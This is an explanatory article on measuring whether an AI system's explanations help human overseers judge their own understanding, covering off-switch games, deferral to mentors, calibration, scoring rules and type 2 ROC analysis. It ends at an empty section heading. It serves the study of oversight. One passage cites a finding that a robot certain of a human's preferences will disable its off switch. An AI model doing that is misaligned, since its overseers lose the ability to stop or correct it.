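# Measuring whether an explanation helps an AI overseer know what they do and do not understand

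## Why an overseer should know what they do not understand

Human oversight of an AI system often means that a person, the overseer, must approve an action the system proposes before it happens. The overseer may know less about the matter than the system does, so designers have the system explain its proposals. An explanation succeeds when it gives the overseer knowledge that is relevant to the decision and that they can use without further help. This is called knowledge transfer. When a decision is hard, the overseer rarely understands the whole explanation. They can still decide well if they can tell which part they understood and can get help with the rest. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, thinking about one's own thinking, and have worked on measuring it since the 1970s.

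### A case: deleting some files

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a case small enough to work through by hand. A user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained code that works on one version but not the other, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Modern code crashes the old system. Legacy code on the new system fails harmlessly. The payoffs from running the code are these, and leaving the files alone scores 0:

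| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running anything. If it can only ask, the user does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which earns 1 point on average. If it can also tell her which kind of code it has, and she understands, she approves exactly when the code fits and earns 2 points on average.

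In practice, the assistant would inform the user with an explanation, such as a paragraph on how the script removes files and which parts of the system it relies on. The user, who does not write code, can then approve the script, refuse it, ask the assistant for more, or pass the case to a colleague who does write code. Her first-order judgment is her answer about the case itself, here that the code suits her machine. Her confidence is the probability she gives that this judgment is correct.

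### Why an AI system would defer, and when that helps

The assistant could also have run the code without asking. Theorists have therefore looked for designs in which asking best serves the system's own goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. The robot aims to serve the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. A rational human stops the plan only when it is bad for her, so the robot loses nothing by waiting and avoids the bad cases. The gain from waiting is the plan's average value when the human can stop it, counting a stopped plan as zero, minus the value of the robot's best option without her.

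That gain exists only if the human's choice tracks the value of the plan. If she presses the button at random, waiting never beats the better of acting and shutting down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. When the human sometimes errs, waiting is worth more if the robot is very uncertain and her approval rises steeply with the value of the plan, and less if the robot already has a strong estimate and she often overrules it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that a robot that is certain of an imperfectly rational human's preferences will disable the switch.

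Other systems ask for help because they plan for the worst. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined an idealised agent that weighs many candidate models of the world. It keeps enough of them to cover, for example, 95 per cent of its belief, and chooses the plan that does best under the least favourable one. The agent lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action when the mentor looks likely to do clearly better than this cautious plan, or when the plan is worth nothing. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often. With enough pessimism, it also probably never causes an unprecedented event, within a broad class of events that a computer could detect, before the mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect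 more simply. Their agent treats a huge loss as possible although it has never experienced one, and defers to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a threshold. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks when a situation is unlike any it has met, because some errors cannot be undone.

These safety guarantees depend on the mentor. Cohen and Hutter's theorem allows for the mentor causing the catastrophe, and Ebtekar and Cohen's protection holds only while the mentors never trigger the bad event themselves. The overseer in the file case also has a harder job than a mentor, because it has to recognise whether a plan that came from elsewhere is dangerous, while a mentor takes over and so needs to know only one safe thing to do. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one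 so complicated that they would never have taken it on their own.

In theory, a good explanation makes this easier. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the pair loses nothing by leaving every decision to the human. They also show that this guarantee doesn't extend to partial communication, by constructing games in which adding one available message changes the AI's optimal play from always asking to hardly ever asking. Even in the file case, with no messages, the pair does best when the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which earns 1.75 points, compared with 1 for always asking. The proofs also assume that the human is perfectly rational and understands every message, which is doubtful for people reading technical explanations.

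### Monitoring and control

The psychologist John Flavell introduced the concept of metacognition in a 1979 paper. Katyal and Fleming (2024) recount in *The future of metacognition research* that Flavell described a classroom in which older and younger pupils studied for a while and then said they were ready for a test. The older pupils were usually right and the younger ones usually wrong, so a teacher could safely act only on what the older pupils said.

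Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, gave the idea a formal framework. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the work on the task, and a meta level, which holds a running model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information to the meta level about how the work is going. Control is the meta level starting, continuing or stopping some piece of work. When the user in the file case works out whether the script suits her machine, she is working at the object level. Her sense that she has not quite followed the paragraph comes from monitoring, and asking for more or walking over to the colleague's desk is control.

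A person's decision about whether to seek more information can be no better than their judgment of what they already understand. Nelson and Narens report an experiment in which students could study each item on a list for as long as they liked, and were told to continue until they were sure they would get a perfect score on a test. They then recalled 49 per cent of the items. They had stopped too early because they thought they were ready. The experiment concerned memory and allowed only one pass through the list, so the figure does not carry over to overseers, but the same mechanism probably applies to them, because a person who feels sure has no reason to ask for anything more.

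Explanations can also mislead an overseer about how much it understands. People judge how well they are doing partly by how easy the thinking feels, which is often a fair guide. But the *Metacognition* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people reasoning in a hurry overlook relevant aspects of a problem, and the ease of their responses creates an illusion of being correct. A fluent explanation may be just as easy to read for someone who has missed its point.

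Confidence can still be useful evidence. Nelson and Narens compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers trusted what they saw through it, whereas a specialist in optics studies the telescope itself to learn where it is accurate and where it distorts. Anyone who tests overseers should likewise treat their confidence as data and check it against cases whose answers the tester knows.

### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

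That comparison can go wrong through poor calibration or poor metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct, so someone whose confidence averages 70 per cent should be right about 70 per cent of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity, which some authors call resolution, is how well confidence separates a person's correct judgments from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe it as the distance between two distributions of confidence ratings, one for correct answers and one for errors. A general tendency towards over- or underconfidence shifts both distributions up or down the scale and need not change the distance between them.

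*Knowing (Not) to Know*, a study of how explanations of an AI's reasoning affect professionals' confidence in themselves, describes a loan officer who knows how many of her predictions are right but not which ones. She assesses three applicants and correctly believes that she has two of them right. However, she is as sure of the wrong prediction as she is of one correct prediction, and she doubts the other correct one. The table illustrates her case with invented numbers and adds a colleague who reached the same three answers.

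| Applicant | Prediction | Loan officer's confidence | Colleague's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 90% | 99% |
| B | Wrong | 90% | 85% |
| C | Correct | 20% | 99% |
| Average | 2 of 3 correct | 67% | 94% |

The loan officer is well calibrated over the task as a whole, but her confidence is a misleading guide to which case she got wrong. If she passes on the case she is least sure of, she gives away C, which she had right, and keeps B, which she had wrong. Her colleague is badly overconfident but correctly passes on B. If the rule is instead to ask for help whenever they are less than 80 per cent sure, the colleague never asks, and the loan officer asks about the wrong applicant. A rule that ranks cases therefore needs only sensitivity, while a rule with a fixed threshold also needs calibration.

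Three cases are far too few for a reliable measurement. A stricter test of calibration, which checks each level of confidence separately, would also fail the loan officer, since only half of her 90 per cent predictions are right. But even the stricter test would pass a person who was right two times in three and gave 67 per cent as their confidence every time, and that person's confidence would not help decide which case to hand over.

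### What an accuracy test misses

The loan officer and her colleague score the same on an accuracy test. How much that matters depends on what they can do with their doubts, and the file case allows a rough answer. Garber and colleagues do not model a user who fails to follow an explanation, but adding one takes a little arithmetic. Suppose the assistant always asks and always explains, and the user understands half of the explanations. For the rest, she guesses which kind of code she is looking at and is right half the time. She therefore identifies the code correctly in three cases out of four.

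If she trusts all her readings equally, she earns 1.125 points on average, hardly more than the 1 point she would earn with no explanation. If she knows that she is wrong a quarter of the time, but not when, she can earn 1.25 by approving everything on version 2.0, where a mistake loses fewer points. If she knows which of her readings are guesses, she can ignore those and do what she would have done without an explanation, which earns 1.5. If she can also pass those cases to the colleague who writes code, she earns 2, minus the value of the colleague's time. In all four cases, she identifies the code correctly 75 per cent of the time before she calls on anyone.

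The exact figures depend on the invented payoffs, but the ordering makes sense more generally. The example also shows how much an explanation has to help before asking is worthwhile. Even 1.5 is less than the 1.75 that the pair earns when the assistant runs legacy code without asking. If the user has no colleague to turn to, always asking earns more than not asking only if she understands more than three-quarters of the explanations. That threshold generously assumes she knows which ones she understands.

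How well people can judge their own answers also depends on how much they know about the task, which complicates the measurement. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who guesses on every case cannot tell which answers are right. An explanation that improves people's answers will therefore tend to raise their metacognitive sensitivity too, even if they have become no better at judging themselves. Researchers therefore also use metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's skill at the task would allow.

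A test of an explanation should answer three questions. Does the overseer know more about the case than they would have without it? Can they tell what they know from what they don't, so that their confidence is lower where they are wrong? And do they act on that by refusing, passing the case on or asking for more when they should? An explanation can help with one of these without helping with the others. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, for instance, estate agents became less overconfident after seeing explanations but not measurably better at pricing flats. An overseer may also doubt the right cases and still approve them because asking a busy colleague is slow.

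## Choosing the cases and asking for confidence

In a test session, the overseer works through a set of cases. For each one, they read the AI system's proposed action and its explanation, judge whether the action is safe, and state how sure they are. The tester determines the right answers beforehand and later compares them with the overseer's responses. Most of the evidence on how to run such a session comes from experiments in psychology and economics where participants compared clouds of dots or made guesses about urns of coloured balls. These tasks are much simpler than judging whether a proposed script is safe, but the experimenters knew the right answer to every one.

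### Cases with a settled answer

Each case needs one question with two possible answers, and a way to find out which is right. In the file case, the question could be whether the script will run on this machine without crashing it, and the tester can find out by running it on a spare machine. If nobody can try the action, independent specialists can judge it instead. The tester should drop cases on which the specialists disagree, because an overseer may be right to be unsure about those cases. Dropping them makes the test less like the overseer's real job, which includes disputed cases.

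Evaluators should ask about the facts of the case separately from whether to approve. A user who thinks a script is 60 per cent likely to be safe may sensibly refuse it because a crash would be expensive. If evaluators record only her refusal and then ask how sure she is that she was correct, she could reasonably say 40 per cent, meaning the chance that the script is unsafe, or 95 per cent, meaning her confidence that refusing was the right decision.

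Confidence can only separate right answers from wrong ones if there are enough of both, so the cases must vary in difficulty or be moderately hard. Massoni, Gajdos and Vergnaud (2014), in *Confidence measurement in the light of signal detection theory*, mixed five levels of difficulty. Their 113 participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and said which held more. The circles held equal numbers at the hardest level and differed by 25 dots at the easiest. The experimenters adjusted the three levels in between for each person during practice. From hardest to easiest, accuracy was 50, 60, 68, 81 and nearly 100 per cent. A tester of overseers can't tune a script so finely, but can try the cases on similar people first and sort the cases by how many people got each one right.

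Katyal and Fleming warn that mixing difficulty levels can make people look better at judging themselves than they are, because variation in difficulty is itself a cue to confidence. Noticing that a case is hard is a large part of what the test is meant to measure in an overseer. But an overseer might notice it only from the length of the script or the number of unfamiliar words, without following the explanation. The tester should therefore include some short hard cases and some long easy ones, and record each case's level in order to also analyze the results within each level, if there are enough cases in each.

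The AI must be wrong in some of the cases. Otherwise, an overseer who calls everything safe gets a perfect score and is right to be confident. A deployed system may err so rarely that a realistic session would contain one error or none, so the tester has to include more errors than an overseer would normally see. Participants should know roughly how many to expect, because otherwise their overconfidence may show only that they assumed the AI was more accurate. The errors should fall on both easy and hard cases, and the explanations for wrong proposals should be as long and fluent as the others, so that participants can't spot the errors from the writing alone.

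### Answer first, then confidence

People judge their answers more accurately after giving them than before. In *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016), participants did 200 rounds of a dots task and rated their confidence after every answer. Before every fifth round, they also predicted their chance of getting it right, without having seen the dots. Among the 39 people analysed, the ratings after answering distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but the predictions did no better than chance. Overconfidence was about the same in both, and people who were overconfident in one tended to be overconfident in the other (a correlation of 0.43).

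The design explains part of that gap. Every round was equally difficult, so the sensible prediction was the same number each time, and a constant prediction cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who has read the explanation but not yet answered has more information to base a prediction on, but answering first probably still helps. Fleming and colleagues cite an anagram experiment in which people rated their confidence more accurately after deciding than before, even when they had already seen the suggested solution. Committing to an answer, and noticing how hard that was, seems to help people judge whether they are right.

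An earlier judgment is still useful, because an overseer decides whether to ask for more before giving a final answer. To study that decision, a tester can ask for a prediction between the explanation and the answer, but should do so on separate cases. Fleming and colleagues excluded every rating that followed a prediction in the same round, in case the prediction had biased the rating towards the same number.

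### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An overseer can be sure of their own answer, sure of the AI, or sure that they have understood, and a question such as "How confident do you feel about this?" leaves them to choose which to report. These wordings keep the three apart:

| What the tester wants to know | Model wording | What the tester can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own answer | "You answered that this action is safe. What is the probability, from 50 to 100 per cent, that your answer is correct?" | The settled answer to the case |
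| Confidence in the AI | "Before you read the explanation: what is the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the AI is right about this case?" | Whether the AI was right |
| Felt understanding | "How well do you feel you understand why the AI thinks this action is safe?" (1 = not at all, 7 = well enough to explain it to a colleague) | Separate questions about the content of the explanation |

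The tester scores only the overseer's confidence in their own answer, which the overseer should give as a probability. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of 4 means little outside the experiment. With a rating of 70 per cent, the tester can check how often answers given that rating are right.

Overseers estimate how likely the AI is to be right before they read the explanation, because afterwards the estimate would add almost nothing to their own answer and confidence. Suppose the AI says that a script is safe, and an overseer who has read the explanation is 80 per cent sure it is unsafe. If they are consistent, they give the AI a 20 per cent chance of being right. If they had agreed with the AI and been equally sure, they would give it 80 per cent. The earlier estimate measures how much the overseer trusted the AI on that case before seeing the explanation.

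Trust in the AI can produce good confidence scores without understanding. An overseer who always accepts the AI's answer and always says 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Another overseer might understand the explanation completely but say 50 per cent, because the script is safe only under a setting they cannot check. Asking overseers how well they understood the explanation helps to distinguish these cases, although a feeling of understanding can be mistaken. This question should come after the confidence question, so that thinking about their understanding does not affect the confidence rating the test depends on.

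### Asking about each case

One overall rating cannot show whether a person lacks metacognitive sensitivity or simply rates everything high, as Fleming and Lau point out, so asking only at the end how many cases the overseer got right would save time but leave this unclear. The question is also hard to answer, because a belief about a proportion is a whole distribution and the respondent must decide which point of it to report. For this reason, Healy's *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for people who run economics experiments, recommends asking for the probability of a single event instead.

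It is also worth asking participants at the end how competent they feel overall, because people act on that general view, for instance when they agree to take on a kind of work. The view seems to develop from their confidence in single cases. In an experiment that Katyal and Fleming describe, people's confidence from round to round predicted how they judged their performance over the whole block, and their actual accuracy predicted nothing more once the experimenters controlled for that confidence.

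A questionnaire about a person's general self-knowledge is an even poorer substitute. Katyal and Fleming object that it presupposes the ability it is meant to measure. Someone with a good memory who knows it will rate their memory highly, but so may someone with a bad memory who hasn't noticed. Double (2025) tested this objection in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*. Double first built an eight-item questionnaire with the help of 300 people. Half the items concern the habit of checking oneself ("I always assess my performance") and half concern accuracy ("I know when I am performing well"). The questionnaire was good by the usual statistical standards, and people answered its items consistently.

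A new group then did two tasks and filled in the questionnaire about four weeks later. In one task, they saw two boxes of dots for 0.3 seconds and chose the one with more dots. They did this 108 times after practice. In the other, they solved 12 Raven's matrices, which are puzzles where you find the missing piece of a pattern. They rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "guessing" to "certain". The analysis covers the 179 people who completed both sessions. Only 87 of them rated their confidence on the matrices, because earlier studies had found that asking for confidence can change how well people do. Double found no sign of that here. The table gives the correlations with the total questionnaire score, and an asterisk marks those that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

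| Measured in the task | Dots | Matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.15* | −0.23* |
| Average confidence | +0.30* | +0.10 |
| Rank correlation of confidence with being right | −0.15* | −0.23* |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | −0.14 | −0.28* |
| Metacognitive sensitivity, from a signal-detection model | −0.09 | not calculated |
| Metacognitive efficiency | −0.11 | not calculated |

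People who described themselves as good at monitoring were more confident on the dots and did slightly worse on both tasks. None of the measures of monitoring rose with the questionnaire score. Double concludes that such self-reports are "reliably false", which goes further than the table supports. The significant negative correlations are small and come from simple measures that also shift with skill and with a general tendency to give high ratings. The two measures that best allow for these influences showed no reliable relation. The four items about accuracy, which come closest to claiming good self-knowledge, did not correlate significantly with any monitoring measure. The questionnaire also asked about life in general, while the tasks were narrow. An earlier review of 23 studies, which Double cites, used a broader mix of measures and found a weak positive correlation of 0.22. Even that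 would be far too weak for choosing overseers or judging explanations. A tester who asks people whether an explanation helped them see the limits of their understanding should treat the answers as opinions about the explanation.

### The scale and feedback

With two possible answers, a scale from 50 to 100 per cent is enough for most purposes. An overseer who thinks their answer is less than 50 per cent likely to be right should have given the other one, so 50 means a pure guess. Fleming and colleagues used this scale in steps of 10. A scale from 0 to 100 lets people report that they have noticed a mistake, which matters if they see new information after answering. *Postdecision Evidence Integration and Depressive Symptoms*, another study with a dots task, used a slider from 0 to 100 with 50 marked in the middle. Some people may take 0 to mean "I was guessing", when it means "I am certainly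 wrong". It helps to label the points in words, or to let people change their answer and then rate their confidence on the shorter scale.

The starting position of a slider also matters. Massoni and colleagues gave participants who were not paid for their ratings a slider that started at 75 per cent, and a large share of the answers stayed there. Asking people to type a number into an empty box avoids this.

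Overseers should get feedback during practice but not during the main task. If they learn after every case whether they were right, they also learn how often the AI is right and how well they are doing overall, and their later confidence will partly reflect this. Fleming and colleagues gave feedback only during practice, as did Double. If people need encouragement in a long session, a total score after each block reveals less than feedback on every case, and *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes an experiment that did this. However, if the test is for a job in which overseers quickly find out how their decisions turned out, it should include feedback to match those conditions.

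### Paying for truthful confidence

Participants may round their confidence up to look competent, or not bother to think about it. Economists try to prevent this by paying for accurate probabilities, but the obvious payment rule rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a participant who states a confidence *q* earns *q* euros if their answer is right and 1 − *q* euros if it is wrong. Anyone who believes they are more than 50 per cent likely to be right then earns the most on average by claiming certainty. For example, someone who believes they are 80 per cent likely to be right earns 68 cents on average by saying so and 80 cents by saying 100 per cent.

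A quadratic scoring rule corrects this by charging for the square of the error. The payment is 1 − (1 − *q*)² euros if the answer is right and 1 − *q*² if it is wrong. If the overseer really believes that they are right with probability *p*, they expect to earn

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*)[1 − *q*²] = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The overseer controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the payment otherwise. Telling the truth therefore pays best. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides, reaches the same result by calculus. For someone who believes 80 per cent, the payments in cents are these:

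| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 70% | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 80% | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 90% | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 80 |

On a scale from 0 to 100, the same person could deliberately give the wrong answer, state 20 per cent, and still expect 84 cents. A scale from 50 to 100 prevents this, because the best they could do with the wrong answer is to state 50 per cent and earn 75 cents. A fixed bonus for each right answer also prevents it, and keeps the incentive to state one's confidence truthfully.

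The calculation assumes that people care only about their average earnings. Many would accept slightly lower average earnings to avoid a bad result, and the table shows that they can guarantee 75 cents by stating 50 per cent. Risk aversion therefore moves stated confidence towards 50 per cent. For example, someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment does best to state about 74 per cent when their actual confidence is 80, so a tester would underestimate their confidence.

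*The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) introduced the binarised scoring rule, which removes this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The cents in the table become percentage chances, so an overseer who states 80 per cent has a 96 per cent chance of the prize if right and a 36 per cent chance if wrong. The overseer either wins the prize or doesn't, so they can't play safe by aiming for a middling payment. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should therefore state their true confidence, however much they dislike risk.

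The binarised rule encourages honest reports only if people see that honesty gives them the best chance of winning, and many don't. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the chance that a red urn had been selected and asked them to report it back, under the binarised rule with a prize of $8. When the screen showed the chance of winning for each possible report, 41.5 per cent of reports were false, and they leaned towards 50 per cent. If the true chance of red is 80 per cent, reporting 70 looks attractive because the chance of winning falls by only 5 percentage points if the urn is red and rises by 15 if it is blue. People overlook that red is four times as likely. When the experimenters withheld the numbers and said only that honesty gave the best chance of winning, false reports fell to 21.7 per cent and the lean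 towards 50 per cent disappeared. The distortion can hide real differences between groups. In a further experiment, Danz and colleagues found the usual gap in overconfidence between men and women only when they withheld the numbers.

Another method is to have people compare their answer with a lottery. The overseer states the lowest chance of winning a prize at which they would rather play a lottery than win the prize only if their answer is right. The computer then draws a chance at random. If it is higher than the stated number, the overseer plays a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they win the prize if their answer is right. Overseers who overstate their confidence sometimes miss a better lottery, and those who understate it sometimes play a worse one. Massoni and colleagues found that confidence reported this way was closer to what a model predicted from people's accuracy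 than confidence from unpaid ratings or a quadratic rule. Almost two-thirds of the reports under the quadratic rule were exactly 50 or 100 per cent. Risk aversion can explain the 50s but not the 100s. The presentation may have been partly responsible, because participants chose from a menu of payments with no probabilities shown.

Online experiments give less support for paying people at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarised rule produced larger errors than simply asking, and took people more time and effort. The lottery comparison also reduced accuracy, though by less. Massoni and colleagues explained their method at length in a laboratory and gave feedback over 100 rounds, which may explain the difference.

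For professional overseers who already take the task seriously, an unpaid question that asks for a probability is a reasonable default. If the tester pays, the binarised rule is a good choice, provided the tester tells participants only that honest reports give them the best chance of the prize and that they can see the formula afterwards if they want. Danz and colleagues made that offer to 60 students, and one accepted.

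## Scoring confidence against correct answers

After the session, the tester knows how sure the overseer was of each answer and whether it was right. Three hypothetical overseers show how the choice of score affects the results. Each judged whether 100 proposed actions were safe and was right 70 times.

| Overseer | Stated confidence | Cases | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 90% | 50 | 45 |
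| | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| C | 95% | 50 | 45 |
| | 80% | 50 | 25 |

A reports the same confidence in every case, while B reports lower confidence for the half of the answers that are guesses. C separates the cases exactly as B does but reports higher confidence.

### The calibration curve and average overconfidence

To draw a calibration curve, the tester groups the cases by stated confidence and plots the share of right answers in each group against that confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, where the two are equal, and points below it show overconfidence. A has a single point and B has two, all on the diagonal. C has one point slightly below it, at 95 per cent confidence (90 per cent right), and another far below, at 80 per cent (50 per cent right). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show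 how many cases each point represents, so it helps to print the number beside each point.

The simplest summary is average overconfidence, which is average stated confidence minus the share of right answers:

overconfidence = *Q* − *S*.

For A and B, *Q* and *S* are both 70 per cent, so the result is zero. C's average confidence is 87.5 per cent, which gives 17.5 percentage points of overconfidence.

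As with the loan officer, errors can cancel out and give a result of zero. If B had said 80 per cent instead of 90 and 60 per cent instead of 50, B would have been underconfident by 10 points on half the cases and overconfident by 10 on the other half, but the average would still have been zero.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error prevents this cancelling by ignoring the direction of each gap. The tester divides the *N* cases into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ cases with average confidence *q*ₖ and a share *s*ₖ of right answers, then

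expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*q*ₖ − *s*ₖ|.

This is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with larger bins counting for more. It is zero for A and B. For C it is half of 5 points plus half of 30, or 17.5 points, which equals C's average overconfidence because C is overconfident in both bins. For the version of B who said 80 and 60 per cent, it is 10 points.

That last result depends on the bins. If a single bin covered everything from 60 to 80 per cent, the two gaps would cancel and the error would be zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that grouping different levels of confidence can never raise the true calibration error and may hide almost all of it. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed the true error was at least twice as large.

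The edges of the bins also matter, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If one bin ends at 70 per cent and the next begins there, the tester must decide where to put every answer of exactly 70. Language models also tend to report round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of how models report their confidence, describes one whose answers clustered on values such as 95 and 100. The model's measured error changed by up to about 13 per cent when the study used 20 bins instead of 10. If overseers answer in steps of 10 from 50 to 100, the tester can avoid the problem by treating each of the six levels as its own group.

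### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score needs no bins. For each case, the tester takes the stated confidence *q* and subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average of the squares:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)², where *c*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Lower scores are better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores zero, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The quadratic payment rule described earlier pays one euro minus this squared error, so A would earn an average of 79 cents per case, B 83 and C 78.

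A's score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. B scores 0.09 on the cases marked 90 per cent and 0.25 on the guesses, an average of 0.17. C scores 0.0925 and 0.34, an average of about 0.216. C therefore has the worst score, although C's confidence is a much better guide than A's to which answers are wrong.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score into parts that explain such results. Take all the cases on which an overseer states the same confidence *q*ₖ and is right with frequency *s*ₖ. Their average squared error is

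*s*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ)² + (1 − *s*ₖ)*q*ₖ² = *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ) + (*q*ₖ − *s*ₖ)².

The last term is the cost of stating the wrong number. The term before it would remain even if the overseer stated exactly the right number for the group. Averaging over all the groups and rearranging gives

Brier score = *S*(1 − *S*) + Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*q*ₖ − *s*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*s*ₖ − *S*)².

The base uncertainty, *S*(1 − *S*), is the score of someone who states their overall accuracy every time. The calibration term adds the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy. The resolution term measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it lowers the score. The equation is exact only if every case in a group has the same stated confidence.

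| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base uncertainty | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Calibration term (added) | 0 | 0 | 0.046 |
| Resolution term (subtracted) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.216 |

C gains as much as B from sorting the cases, but loses slightly more than that gain by overstating confidence. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful weather forecast should score below the base uncertainty. C fails this standard and would have scored better by saying 70 per cent every time. The standard is too strict for overseers whose numbers someone will use to rank cases, since 25 of C's 30 errors are among the 50 cases C was less sure about.

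Base uncertainty also makes Brier scores hard to compare between people of different skill. Someone who is right on 90 cases out of 100 and always states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.09, far better than B, even if they have no idea which ten answers are wrong. If an explanation improves people's answers, their Brier scores will usually improve too, whether or not their self-knowledge does. A tester should therefore report all three parts of the score.

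*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the resolution term does not show whether higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. An overseer who said 50 per cent on the cases B was sure of and 90 per cent on B's guesses would get the same resolution of 0.04. Only the calibration term, which would rise to 0.16, would show that the overseer's confidence was badly misplaced.

### The type 2 ROC curve

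A tester who only wants to know whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones can use the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which comes from signal detection theory. This curve shows a person's metacognitive sensitivity, meaning how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. An ordinary, or type 1, ROC curve shows how well they tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

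The tester picks a threshold and counts every answer at or above it as high confidence. The share of right answers with high confidence is the type 2 hit rate, and the share of wrong answers with high confidence is the type 2 false alarm rate. At a threshold of 90 per cent, B's hit rate is 45 out of 70, or 64 per cent, and B's false alarm rate is 5 out of 30, or 17 per cent. At a threshold of 50 per cent, every answer counts as high confidence, so both rates are 100 per cent. The tester repeats this for each level of confidence, plots the hit rates against the false alarm rates, and joins the points, starting from the point where both rates are zero.

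The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. B's 70 right and 30 wrong answers form 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and the lower in 125, and the two tie in 850. The area is therefore (1,125 + 425)/2,100, or 0.74. C's area is the same because its confidence levels of 95 and 80 per cent rank the cases in the same order as B's 90 and 50. A's pairs are all ties, so A's area is 0.5, which is what random confidence would produce on average. The overseer with B's confidence reversed gets 0.26, so the area, unlike resolution, shows the reversal.

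Most statistical software can calculate this area, but the tester must enter which answers were right, not which actions were safe. Otherwise, the software will calculate the type 1 area. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives the same warning about scoring AI systems.

Simpler measures of sensitivity can mislead. For example, average confidence when right minus average confidence when wrong is 19 points for B but only 7 for C, although both rank the cases identically. The difference is smaller for C because C's confidence ratings are closer together on the scale.

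Another measure is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which memory researchers have long used. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer has more confidence than the wrong one, minus the number in which it has less, divided by the sum of the two. Gamma ranges from −1, a perfect negative relationship, to +1, a perfect positive one (Higham and Higham, 2018, *New improved gamma*). B and C both get (1,125 − 125)/1,250, or 0.8.

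Gamma's weakness is that it leaves out tied pairs. It is undefined for A, because all of A's pairs are tied and the formula divides by zero. If A said 75 per cent on just one case, and that answer was right, gamma would be 1, its highest possible value, while the type 2 area would rise only from 0.5 to 0.507. Fleming and Lau also object that gamma changes with a person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, so a difference between two groups may come from how they use the scale.

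They recommend the type 2 area because in theory it is free of this bias, as long as the overseer keeps using different numbers for different degrees of certainty. If C became confident enough to rate every answer at 95 per cent, the area would fall to 0.5. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, measured how much confidence affects the scores by recoding the ratings from three existing experiments so that the same people appeared more or less confident. The type 2 area rose with average confidence and gamma fell, both by medium-to-large amounts. The area is still the better choice, but a tester who finds that an explanation raised it should also check whether people simply became more confident. The area also rises with skill at the task, which needs a separate correction.

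### What recalibration can repair

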